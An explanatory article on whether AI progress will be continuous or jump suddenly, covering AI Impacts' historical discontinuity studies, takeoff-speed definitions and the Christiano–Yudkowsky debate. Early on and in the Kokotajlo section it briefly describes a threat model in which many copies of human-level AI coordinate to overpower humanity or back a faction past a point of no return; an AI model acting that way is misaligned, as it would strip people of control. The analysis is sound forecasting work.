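# Continuous versus discontinuous AI progress and the risk of AI systems outnumbering humans

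## What does it mean for AI progress to be continuous?

Forecasters call progress in artificial intelligence (AI) continuous when it stays close to an extrapolation of the past trend, even if that trend is steep or getting steeper. A discontinuity is a single advance far above the trend. Researchers have disagreed for almost twenty years about which to expect on the way to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can do remotely at a computer. A large discontinuity could give one company, government or AI system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else.

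One claim is that AI may reach and pass human level without a jump in ability. Another is that AI systems may come to outnumber people, because a developer who has trained one human-level system can run many copies of it at once. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together against it. The two claims are compatible, because gradual progress in ability doesn't limit how many copies run on the world's computers. Someone who expects no jump in ability therefore still has to consider how many AI systems there could be.

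The dispute over jumps took shape in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano restated the case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds*. He nonetheless gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Also in 2018, Katja Grace reviewed the arguments for a jump in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an older name for roughly human-level AI. Karnofsky's essay followed in 2022.

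### How to size a jump

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past trends. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Its example is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and gives them Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players. The best program's rating had risen fairly steadily before 2007, when it jumped by the equivalent of a little over five years of earlier progress.

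AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the arithmetic. Suppose the last reading, taken five years ago, was 600 units, the trend adds two units a year, and a new invention now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

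Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once has no discontinuity. The group calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and a jump of more than a hundred years large.

By that standard the chess jump is small, and its size is debatable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which revisits the data, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. Some of the rise also seems to have come from faster computers rather than better programs, because the association began testing some programs on faster machines around the time that Deep Rybka 3 took the lead.

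AI Impacts excludes jumps from zero, because any measure that starts at zero makes an infinite leap when the first example appears, as the world's stock of Xootr scooters did on the first day of production. The arrival of the first human-level AI would therefore be a discontinuity in the interesting sense only if it broke an existing trend, such as the trend in the ability to turn resources into profit.

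Whether progress looks continuous can depend on how it is measured. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per weight of explosive. The group found no clear advance in cost-effectiveness, though it considers the evidence weak. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, but one could equally well track the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton or the number of workers injured.

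The choice of curve matters just as much. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship size to grow exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, where the percentage keeps rising. AI Impacts says it picks the curve by judgement. The claim that AI progress is continuous is therefore incomplete without a measure and a curve. A model's exam score, the price of obtaining that score and the revenue of the company that sells the model can follow three different paths. People can also expect continuity on one dimension and not another. *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) gives the example of expecting a continuous takeoff but a sharp break in how generally AI systems can apply their skills, though in practice researchers who expect smoothness in one place tend to expect it everywhere.

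These meanings differ from the mathematical one, in which a function is continuous if sufficiently small changes in the input produce changes in the output as small as one likes. A staircase of equal steps is discontinuous in this sense, but anyone can extrapolate it after the first few steps, and records in technology nearly always rise in steps. A process can also be mathematically continuous and still shock everyone. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the one before. The number of neutrons after 10,000 generations varies continuously with that multiple, but a thousand neutrons will have almost died out if the multiple is 0.999 and grown to about 22 million if it is 1.001.

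Matthew Barnett, who helped establish the term "continuous", reports in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) that some readers would have preferred "gradual" or "incremental". He also concedes a harder problem, which is that whether progress counts as continuous depends on how far back the observer looks. Anyone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth, but the Industrial Revolution also fits a longer, accelerating trend.

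### Takeoff, and the trouble with measuring it by output

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence on the world to overwhelming influence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: fast takeoffs take minutes to days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. However, it is hard to tell when a takeoff has begun or ended, and Christiano proposed a test that uses economic statistics. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

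At 3% a year, roughly the present growth rate, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Suppose growth was 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years, then 100%. Over the first four years output would multiply by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2.6, so the takeoff would count as slow. If growth instead stayed at 3% for those four years and then jumped to 100%, output would have risen by only about 13% beforehand, and the takeoff would count as fast. "Slow" is relative, since even a four-year doubling requires the world economy to grow about six times as fast as it does now. Barnett points out that the definition also allows a third outcome, in which output never doubles within a year and there is no takeoff to classify.

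AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examines whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. It generalizes the test by looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times that number. Historical estimates of output show two apparent cases, and the Industrial Revolution is not one of them. In one case, output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in four thousand years. The other, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, coincides with the beginnings of agriculture and rests on very sparse records.

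Daniel Kokotajlo, that study's corresponding author, nonetheless rejects output, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), as the measure of AI progress in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks there is a good chance that it comes years before economic growth picks up. To speed up the whole economy, AI may have to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms may have to design products, build factories and displace established rivals. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be far too expensive to have that effect but still be the power behind a political faction.

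Kokotajlo also cites a historical parallel, in which European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700 while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. A reader replied that growth was already unusual by then, since Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported his argument less than he had thought. His main point doesn't depend on it, because it requires only that the abilities that threaten human control and the abilities that raise output may arrive at different times, or take effect after different delays.

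Yudkowsky goes further in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange of messages. He expects output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption limit what earlier AI can contribute. He says people can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is bureaucracy. He therefore readily predicts that no four-year doubling of output will come first, but if he is right, we can learn very little from an ordinary-looking economy about how close dangerous systems are. Christiano treats growth as an indicator of AI's other effects, including those on military power, and both critics deny this link.

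One way to avoid the problem is to measure what AI can do rather than how the economy has used it. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines the length of takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Delays in adoption don't affect this measure, but somebody has to judge what a system could do, which is harder than measuring a growth rate.

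### Continuity is not speed

Christiano's choice of words encouraged people to treat "slow" and "continuous" as synonyms. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* (2020) separates three questions: whether progress jumps relative to its own past, how steeply it climbs, and how much calendar time the climb takes. The last two both concern speed, but they can have different answers, because even a gradual climb takes little time if it starts near the top.

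Barnett had made a similar point in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), using generative adversarial networks, a technique for generating images. In 2014 they produced crude black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 the faces looked almost like photographs. Each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computation, and no project leapt far ahead of the others. The table compares this case with three others. "Slow" and "fast" here describe the pace of progress, excluding any jump.

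| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Rifles: accuracy improved a little each decade | Computer-generated faces: crude to nearly photographic between 2014 and 2018, in small steps |
| Discontinuous | Tallest structures: the first great pyramids, around 2600 BC, beat the trend by more than 1,000 years, but after the Great Pyramid the record stood for nearly 4,000 years | Superconductors: a material found in 1987 beat the trend by 140 years, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41 |

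The rifle example is also Barnett's, and he uses it to show that continuous progress can still leave one side far ahead. Nations that could manufacture rifles had a large advantage over nations that could not, although rifles never improved by a leap. The jumps in the lower row come from AI Impacts. For superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, the measure is the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts.

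In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that a continuous takeoff may be faster than a discontinuous one. If useful AI appears early and improves step by step, developers can use each version to help build the next. If progress instead comes in a late jump, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon holds this view only weakly, but the possibility makes "slow" a misleading name for a continuous takeoff. Speed and discontinuity also pose different risks. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a fast takeoff leaves society too little time to work out a response, while a discontinuous one can take AI beyond what the safeguards in place at the time can handle.

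### Training, running and copying a model

The claim about numbers depends on how developers make and use AI. A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters, with instructions for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. A computer feeds the model enormous quantities of text or other data, repeatedly comparing the model's output with the correct output and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Engineers count this work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, and the total used to create a model is its training compute.

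Inference, or running the finished model, normally leaves its parameters unchanged. A language model reads the text so far, computes the next token (about three quarters of an English word), adds it to the text, and repeats. The computation this takes, called inference compute, grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes.

A copy is one running instance of a trained model. To make another, an operator loads the same file onto more chips, and the new copy has every skill the first gained in training. The supply of chips limits the number of copies, since duplicating the file costs almost nothing. By contrast, each new human surgeon needs decades of upbringing and schooling, however many surgeons already exist.

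Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Cold Takes compares this to the difference between what Microsoft spent to develop Windows and what a customer spends to run it. AI Impacts adds an earlier stage, the search for a design that works, which people generally expect to need even more computation than training. A developer who has just finished training therefore has far more hardware than one copy needs. If training took a million times the computation that one copy uses in a year, the same amount of computation would run a million copies for a year. Karnofsky's figures imply several hundred million copies. Anything that increases the computation each copy uses, such as writing out long reasoning before every answer, lowers the number.

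## How often have past technologies advanced in sudden jumps?

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for discontinuities. Its researchers wanted to know how often such jumps happen in general, as a starting point for judging how likely one is in AI. They found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. However, they looked mainly where they expected to find jumps, so their count is hard to turn into a probability.

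### How AI Impacts looked

The group gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, Facebook, Quora and a bounty on its website. It also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each technology it investigated, it chose measures that had usable historical data and seemed likely to contain a jump, excluding any that could have been contrived to show one. It did not finish investigating around fifty of the suggestions.

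To measure how far ahead of its time a new record was, AI Impacts had to decide what the earlier trend was. Its researchers assumed either a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly had another shape, and they leaned towards the exponential in ambiguous cases. They used the average rate of progress between two data points instead of fitting a line through all of them. They kept the old trend after one jump and switched to a faster one only after two in a row. A single lasting change in the speed of progress could therefore count as two jumps.

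The researchers separated large jumps, which were a hundred years or more ahead of the trend, from moderate ones. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation of it. The Eiffel Tower was nearly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but that jump wasn't robust, because the record had hardly risen since the pyramids.

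AI Impacts completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. (In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the April 2020 summary of the results, Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end.) Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps altogether, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

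| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
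| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
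| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. Some of these trends overlap heavily. The Pyramid of Djoser counts as a jump in three measures of height, and the *Great Eastern* counts as one in two measures of size. When the trends are grouped by case study, nine of the 21 case studies had such a jump.

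### Nuclear weapons, worked through

The measure in this case is relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match a given weight of some other explosive. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the year 800. The best chemical explosive before the atomic bomb, hexanitrobenzene, scored 1.85 in 1942. That is a 3.7-fold improvement in 1,142 years, or a little over 0.1% a year. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500. With exponential growth, the number of years of progress is the logarithm of the new improvement divided by the yearly rate at which the logarithm had been rising:

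ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ [ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142] ≈ 6,805 years

Three years had passed since the last record, so the jump comes to about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 7,000. The figure is very sensitive to the choice of curve, but on this measure the jump is enormous under all three curves considered. A straight line through the same two early points makes it 3.8 million years. An exponential that leaves out gunpowder still gives more than 3,000, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

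The available cost figures give no sign that the first nuclear weapons provided explosive power more cheaply than conventional bombs. According to an anecdote from the time, one bomb cost $25 million, or about $335 million in 2014 dollars. Each bomb had the power of about 20,000 tons of TNT, so the cost was roughly $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT itself cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, also in 2014 dollars. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

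AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason for the difference. When people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for ways to improve it, and there are usually many small improvements to find. Buyers of explosives cared more about cost than about power per kilogram. If this explanation holds generally, jumps should be rarer in the measures people most want to improve, but one case with poor price data can't establish that.

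Writers on AI risk often bring up nuclear weapons, but usually for a different reason. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns a nuclear pile that goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as it grows. The 7,000-year jump seems to have had little to do with chain reactions. It came from the huge difference in energy between chemical bonds and atomic nuclei. The jump is therefore an example of sudden technological progress, but it isn't evidence that AI would behave like a nuclear pile.

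### What the jumps had in common

Several of the ten events happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But no aeroplane could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping until 1919, and by then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as liners. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped in 1919, because it reflected sixteen years of ordinary improvement in aircraft all at once.

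Ballistic missiles are a purer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, while the fastest aeroplane in the AI Impacts data for that year flew at 288 knots. The first missile to cross was therefore bound to beat the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this.

Other jumps seem more like extravagances. As far as Grace could tell, the *Great Eastern* was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it and lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for four decades. The German army wanted the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. It could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but it carried a small payload and wasn't accurate enough to hit anything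 smaller than a city.

Grace found more jumps per trend in measures of a product's features, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to its purpose or value. Counting the less robust jumps, the 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Only three trends came close to measuring overall value for money, and none of them had a jump. These were also the hardest trends to measure, so the researchers may have missed some jumps.

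Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of the 15 such a change coincided with a jump. After the Fairey Delta 2 set an airspeed record in 1956, for example, the average yearly gain rose from 16 miles per hour to 129. Grace says that this link between jumps and changes in rate was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, rather than a return to the old trend from a higher level.

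Many famous inventions turned out not to be jumps. Penicillin made no visible break in the trend of American deaths from syphilis, because the earlier drug already worked, though it was much more unpleasant to take. The printing press had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production, as the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Neither of the two AI trends in the set, chess and image recognition, jumped by ten years' worth of progress.

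### How far the count carries over

AI Impacts picked its trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32% figure is not the chance that a typical technology will jump. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The researchers studied some trends for only part of their history, which biases the figure downward, but this bias is probably much smaller than the upward bias from how they picked the trends.

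The choice of measure also matters. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a message the length of a tweet, this was equal to two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. With enough measures to choose from, one can find either a jump or a smooth curve in almost any important invention.

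A reader of Grace's summary pointed out that measuring jumps in years of progress makes them easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every six months and then an invention multiplies it by a thousand overnight. That is about ten doublings, or five years of progress, so AI Impacts would not record it as a jump, though almost everyone else would.

In *Added techprior database* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably didn't choose them for their jumps. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever advanced discontinuously. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called the jump big in 12 cases, or 24% of the 50: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar,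 radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA.

These judgements are looser than those of AI Impacts, so Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass its stricter test, which gives four in 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher suggested a slightly higher fraction in reply. AI Impacts had also studied seven of the subjects that Sempere listed as plausibly big jumps, and had found large, robust jumps in three. Applying that fraction to all 12 gives about five in 50, or 10%. The two estimates are close, but a sample of seven is weak evidence.

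The same researcher worried that some of Sempere's categories were very broad. Robotics, for instance, contains many technologies, and it would be surprising if none of them had ever advanced in a sudden jump. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones.

Other readers disputed individual cases. One argued that aviation, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR each took a measure from zero to something, and so have little bearing on a trend already under way. Without those four, eight big jumps remain, or 16% of the 50. The same reader said that the petroleum boom after 1850 was a jump in how much oil people used, but perhaps not in their ability to heat homes or travel. Another pointed out that computation per dollar kept improving at nearly the same rate around 1959, when engineers invented the type of transistor that Sempere had in mind.

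A broader objection was that, with enough hindsight, someone can nearly always find a number that rose smoothly before a supposed jump. The critic thought it mattered more whether progress looked sudden to the people who had to respond to it, and asked whether improvements in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. That is a fair question about consequences. Sempere replied that he had been willing to call a technology discontinuous when it went through several quick versions, as radar did during the Second World War. The exchange shows that his count depends heavily on his own sense of what is sudden.

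### Has the world economy ever jumped?

AI Impacts found two apparent cases in which world output doubled in *n* years without first doubling over 4*n* years, which counts as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The second case counts only if output had never before doubled within 24,000 years. That seems likely, because at the slow pace of growth before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

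Both cases depend on estimates of output in societies that left few or no written records, and the data points are a thousand years or more apart. In May 2020 AI Impacts added a note that its supporting spreadsheet was temporarily wrong, but it reported the same two cases when it updated the page that September. After 1300, output doubled within 300 years, although it hadn't doubled in the previous 1,200. That case narrowly misses the list because an earlier doubling was complete by 1200.

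Economic growth accelerated a lot in the later record. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that each doubling of the world economy has tended to multiply its percentage growth rate by 1.4 to 1.7. On that pattern, a doubling that takes *n* years follows one that took between 1.4*n* and 1.7*n* years, well within the 4*n* limit. So even if growth resumed its historical acceleration, the takeoff would count as slow. A fast takeoff would require a sharper acceleration than any in the past five thousand years of estimates.

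### What base rate to use

The base rate of jumps depends heavily on whether it is measured per year or per unit of progress. In Grace's trends, large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per year but accounted for 14% of all progress. A single trend would match both figures if it rose by 100 units over a thousand years, with 14 of those units gained in one year and the rest gradually.

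The yearly rate of jumps is the starting point for estimating whether AI will jump next year, but the share of progress made in jumps is a better guide to whether AI will pass human level in a jump, provided that human level is an ordinary point on the curve. AI Impacts' figure of 14% for that share is probably too high, because AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps. Sempere's survey suggests that 8% to 10% of technologies have ever had a jump of this kind, compared with 32% of the AI Impacts trends. Scaling down the 14% in proportion gives about 4%.

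A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a large, robust jump when AI reaches human level is therefore between 4% and 14%. The range could easily be wrong at both ends, since it combines a biased sample with one person's reading of Wikipedia. AI Impacts has called the base rate of large jumps low, while Grace found them more common than she had expected, though "still not that common". Sempere drew on his forecasting experience to put the chance of a large, robust jump at any stage of AI's development at around 30%, but said he hadn't reached the number in a principled way. The critic who disputed his cases accepted 24% for a big jump somewhere in a field's history but put the chance of one right around human level well below 5%.

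The historical count doesn't show which past technologies AI most resembles. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes over the future of AI are mostly about how technology changes, and only secondarily about the technology itself. The hundred-year threshold also makes these estimates a poor guide to smaller jumps, which could matter a great deal because AI advances so quickly. An advance worth ten years of recent AI progress would be momentous, and 53% of the AI Impacts trends had at least one ten-year jump, although many of those jumps were not robust.

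## Is there reason to expect a jump from AI in particular?

If AI is an ordinary technology, the historical record suggests a roughly 4% to 14% chance that it will make a large jump at human level. Some researchers think AI is unusual in ways that make a jump much more likely. Others think competition between developers makes a jump even less likely than the historical record suggests. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced AI Impacts' collection of arguments for a jump by complaining that years of debate had changed hardly anyone's mind. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing but called the question open.

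### Why a slightly worse version should come first

Christiano's main argument for continuity has three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the very powerful AI itself.
2. The slightly worse version is almost as useful. It would speed up economic growth almost as much and give its owner almost as much military strength.
3. Many people are trying to build such systems and will build whatever pays.

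So somebody will build the slightly worse version first. By the same reasoning, that version should have a slightly worse predecessor, and so on back to the present. Very powerful AI should therefore arrive before incredibly powerful AI.

Christiano also argues from financial incentives. If a company could raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could radically transform the world but not take it over, because that developer would have had six months of enormous profits.

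AI Impacts gives a similar argument with an invented example. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, and today's guns fire them at 100. Manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. When it arrived, bullet speed would jump, but value for money would not jump much, because the new gun would cost so much more.

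Christiano's conclusion depends on a slightly worse version of the technology existing, and on it arriving years earlier. Either premise can fail. Some inventions have no slightly worse version that does the same job. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. In other cases the worse version exists but comes too late to matter. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that an almost-critical nuclear reactor existed about an hour before the first critical one.

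Yudkowsky mainly disputes the second premise. He argues that an AI with 95% of the technology need not have close to 95% of the effect, and says that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He made the same point in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects their 2008 posts and a later live debate, by saying that someone who dials 90% of his phone number correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90% Eliezer Yudkowsky.

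The third premise requires the people investing in AI to know where to look. Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something that people could find out but few have. Yudkowsky thinks much technological progress comes from secrets, in areas with too little funding for anyone to have tried the slightly worse version. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's hardware was trying to build anything like it.

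Christiano accepts that progress can jump in neglected fields. He attributes AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led, and thinks even that jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expects the builders of the first dangerous AI to be competing with an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars on research. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

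### From chimpanzees to humans

The best-known argument for a jump comes from human evolution. Complex animals have existed for about 500 million years, but our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about seven million years ago. In that last 1.4% of the time, one lineage acquired language, mathematics and spaceflight. Astral Codex Ten applies the same proportion to the time since AI research began, which it dates to 1955, and gets about a year. If AI followed the same path, a chimpanzee-level system, which probably couldn't double the world economy, would come only about a year before a human-level one.

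The physical changes were modest by comparison. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky, the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times as large. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to a species that took over the world. By analogy, developers might enlarge their models several times with ordinary results before a further enlargement produces extraordinary ones.

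Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with what humans excel at, such as making technology, doing science and accumulating culture. Some simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at those things, but there was no selection pressure for it. When circumstances changed and the abilities became advantageous, they improved quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs ever better products but forgets to set up a sales department, so its sales leap when it finally does. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they shouldn't miss such easy gains.

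AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to working in groups and sharing what they learn. It also considers a version of the argument based on brain size alone, which holds that more hardware brings disproportionate gains. If so, developers should already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time they reach any given level of ability, leaving no large reserve to produce a jump.

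Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's reply misses what was surprising. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power plants. A fairly small number of genetic changes added competence in a huge range of fields, including many that evolution had never selected for. He infers that some designs for a mind are a small step away from vastly more general ones, and that AI researchers could take such a step too. He concedes that progress towards generality should follow a somewhat different curve when people are aiming for it.

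*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the related objection that evolution can only take small steps, so if it produced rapid change, some small changes to a mind must cause large jumps in intelligence. A method that follows the steepest improvement in intelligence should find those changes more readily than one that doesn't. A reader defended Christiano by suggesting that evolution only recently began selecting for intelligence, which then rose quickly by evolutionary standards but without a sudden jump. A few million years is plenty of time for a continuous rise. On that reading, the human case provides little evidence about whether AI will jump, in either direction.

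### Ngo's critique

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes to chimpanzees, or to other animals, would have made them much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gives a 50% chance of being true. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more capable, which he gives a 30% chance. If the claims were independent, the chance that both hold would be 15%. That slightly understates the chance that Christiano is mostly right, since he could still be so if developers pursued most such changes promptly.

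Ngo offers three possible explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture, with rough probabilities that each is the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful without near-human abilities of other kinds | 40% | Supports a rapid rise |
| Culture would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly | 45% | Supports Christiano |
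| Culture is too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | Supports a rapid rise |

Research on how animals copy one another shows how culture could suddenly become useful. Suppose each animal learns a skill correctly from the last with probability *p*. On average, the first failure comes on attempt number 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 10 at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%. A small gain in accuracy therefore doubles the average time a skill survives, which gives other animals longer to build on it. So a gradual improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. If something similar is true of AI, developers could see a sudden gain even if they try hard at every stage, because an ability that was nearly worthless a year earlier has become valuable.

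The explanation that favours Christiano depends on language being hard to select for, because a speaker gains nothing without a listener and a listener has to worry about lies. Ngo thinks this could have held language back, but notes that altruism faces similar obstacles and still evolved in many species, perhaps by starting among relatives.

Ngo is more sceptical that people will avoid evolution's oversights. Most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticized an early form of them. Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen culture would not have predicted that it could do so much for chimpanzees. We can copy the human example, though we understand it poorly.

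AI also differs from most technologies in that people design it only at a high level. An automatic training process fills in the details, and nobody fully understands them. Ngo thinks this makes it easier for researchers to miss an important idea. Researchers may also fail to get the ability they want, because the training process rewards whatever they can measure. If they train a system on measurable tasks and hope that general intelligence follows, their method is much like evolution. Christiano replies that individual projects do make such mistakes, but the research community as a whole has so far avoided them.

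Ngo argues that the likelihood of a jump depends partly on whether computation and insight are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computation smooths progress by making up for missing insights. If they are complements, each insight is worth more when there is more computation to apply it to. For example, an idea might make a system ten times as effective on today's hardware but a hundred times as effective on hardware five years from now. If researchers overlook the idea for those five years, they will get a much larger jump when they find it. Ngo guesses that AI has been moving from substitutes toward complements as researchers rely less on hand-built knowledge of particular subjects, but he is very unsure.

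Despite all this, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, which seems about right. We can learn from the human case that a modest change to a brain can produce great generality, but not how long AI developers would take to discover such a change.

### A single insight

Another reason to expect a jump is that intelligence might be simple. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a picture in which one key insight turns AI from a brute-force pattern matcher into something truly intelligent, with no gradual progress in between. This is somewhat plausible, since evolution produced human intelligence quickly, and the mental operations needed to play Go might be most of those needed for many other kinds of thinking.

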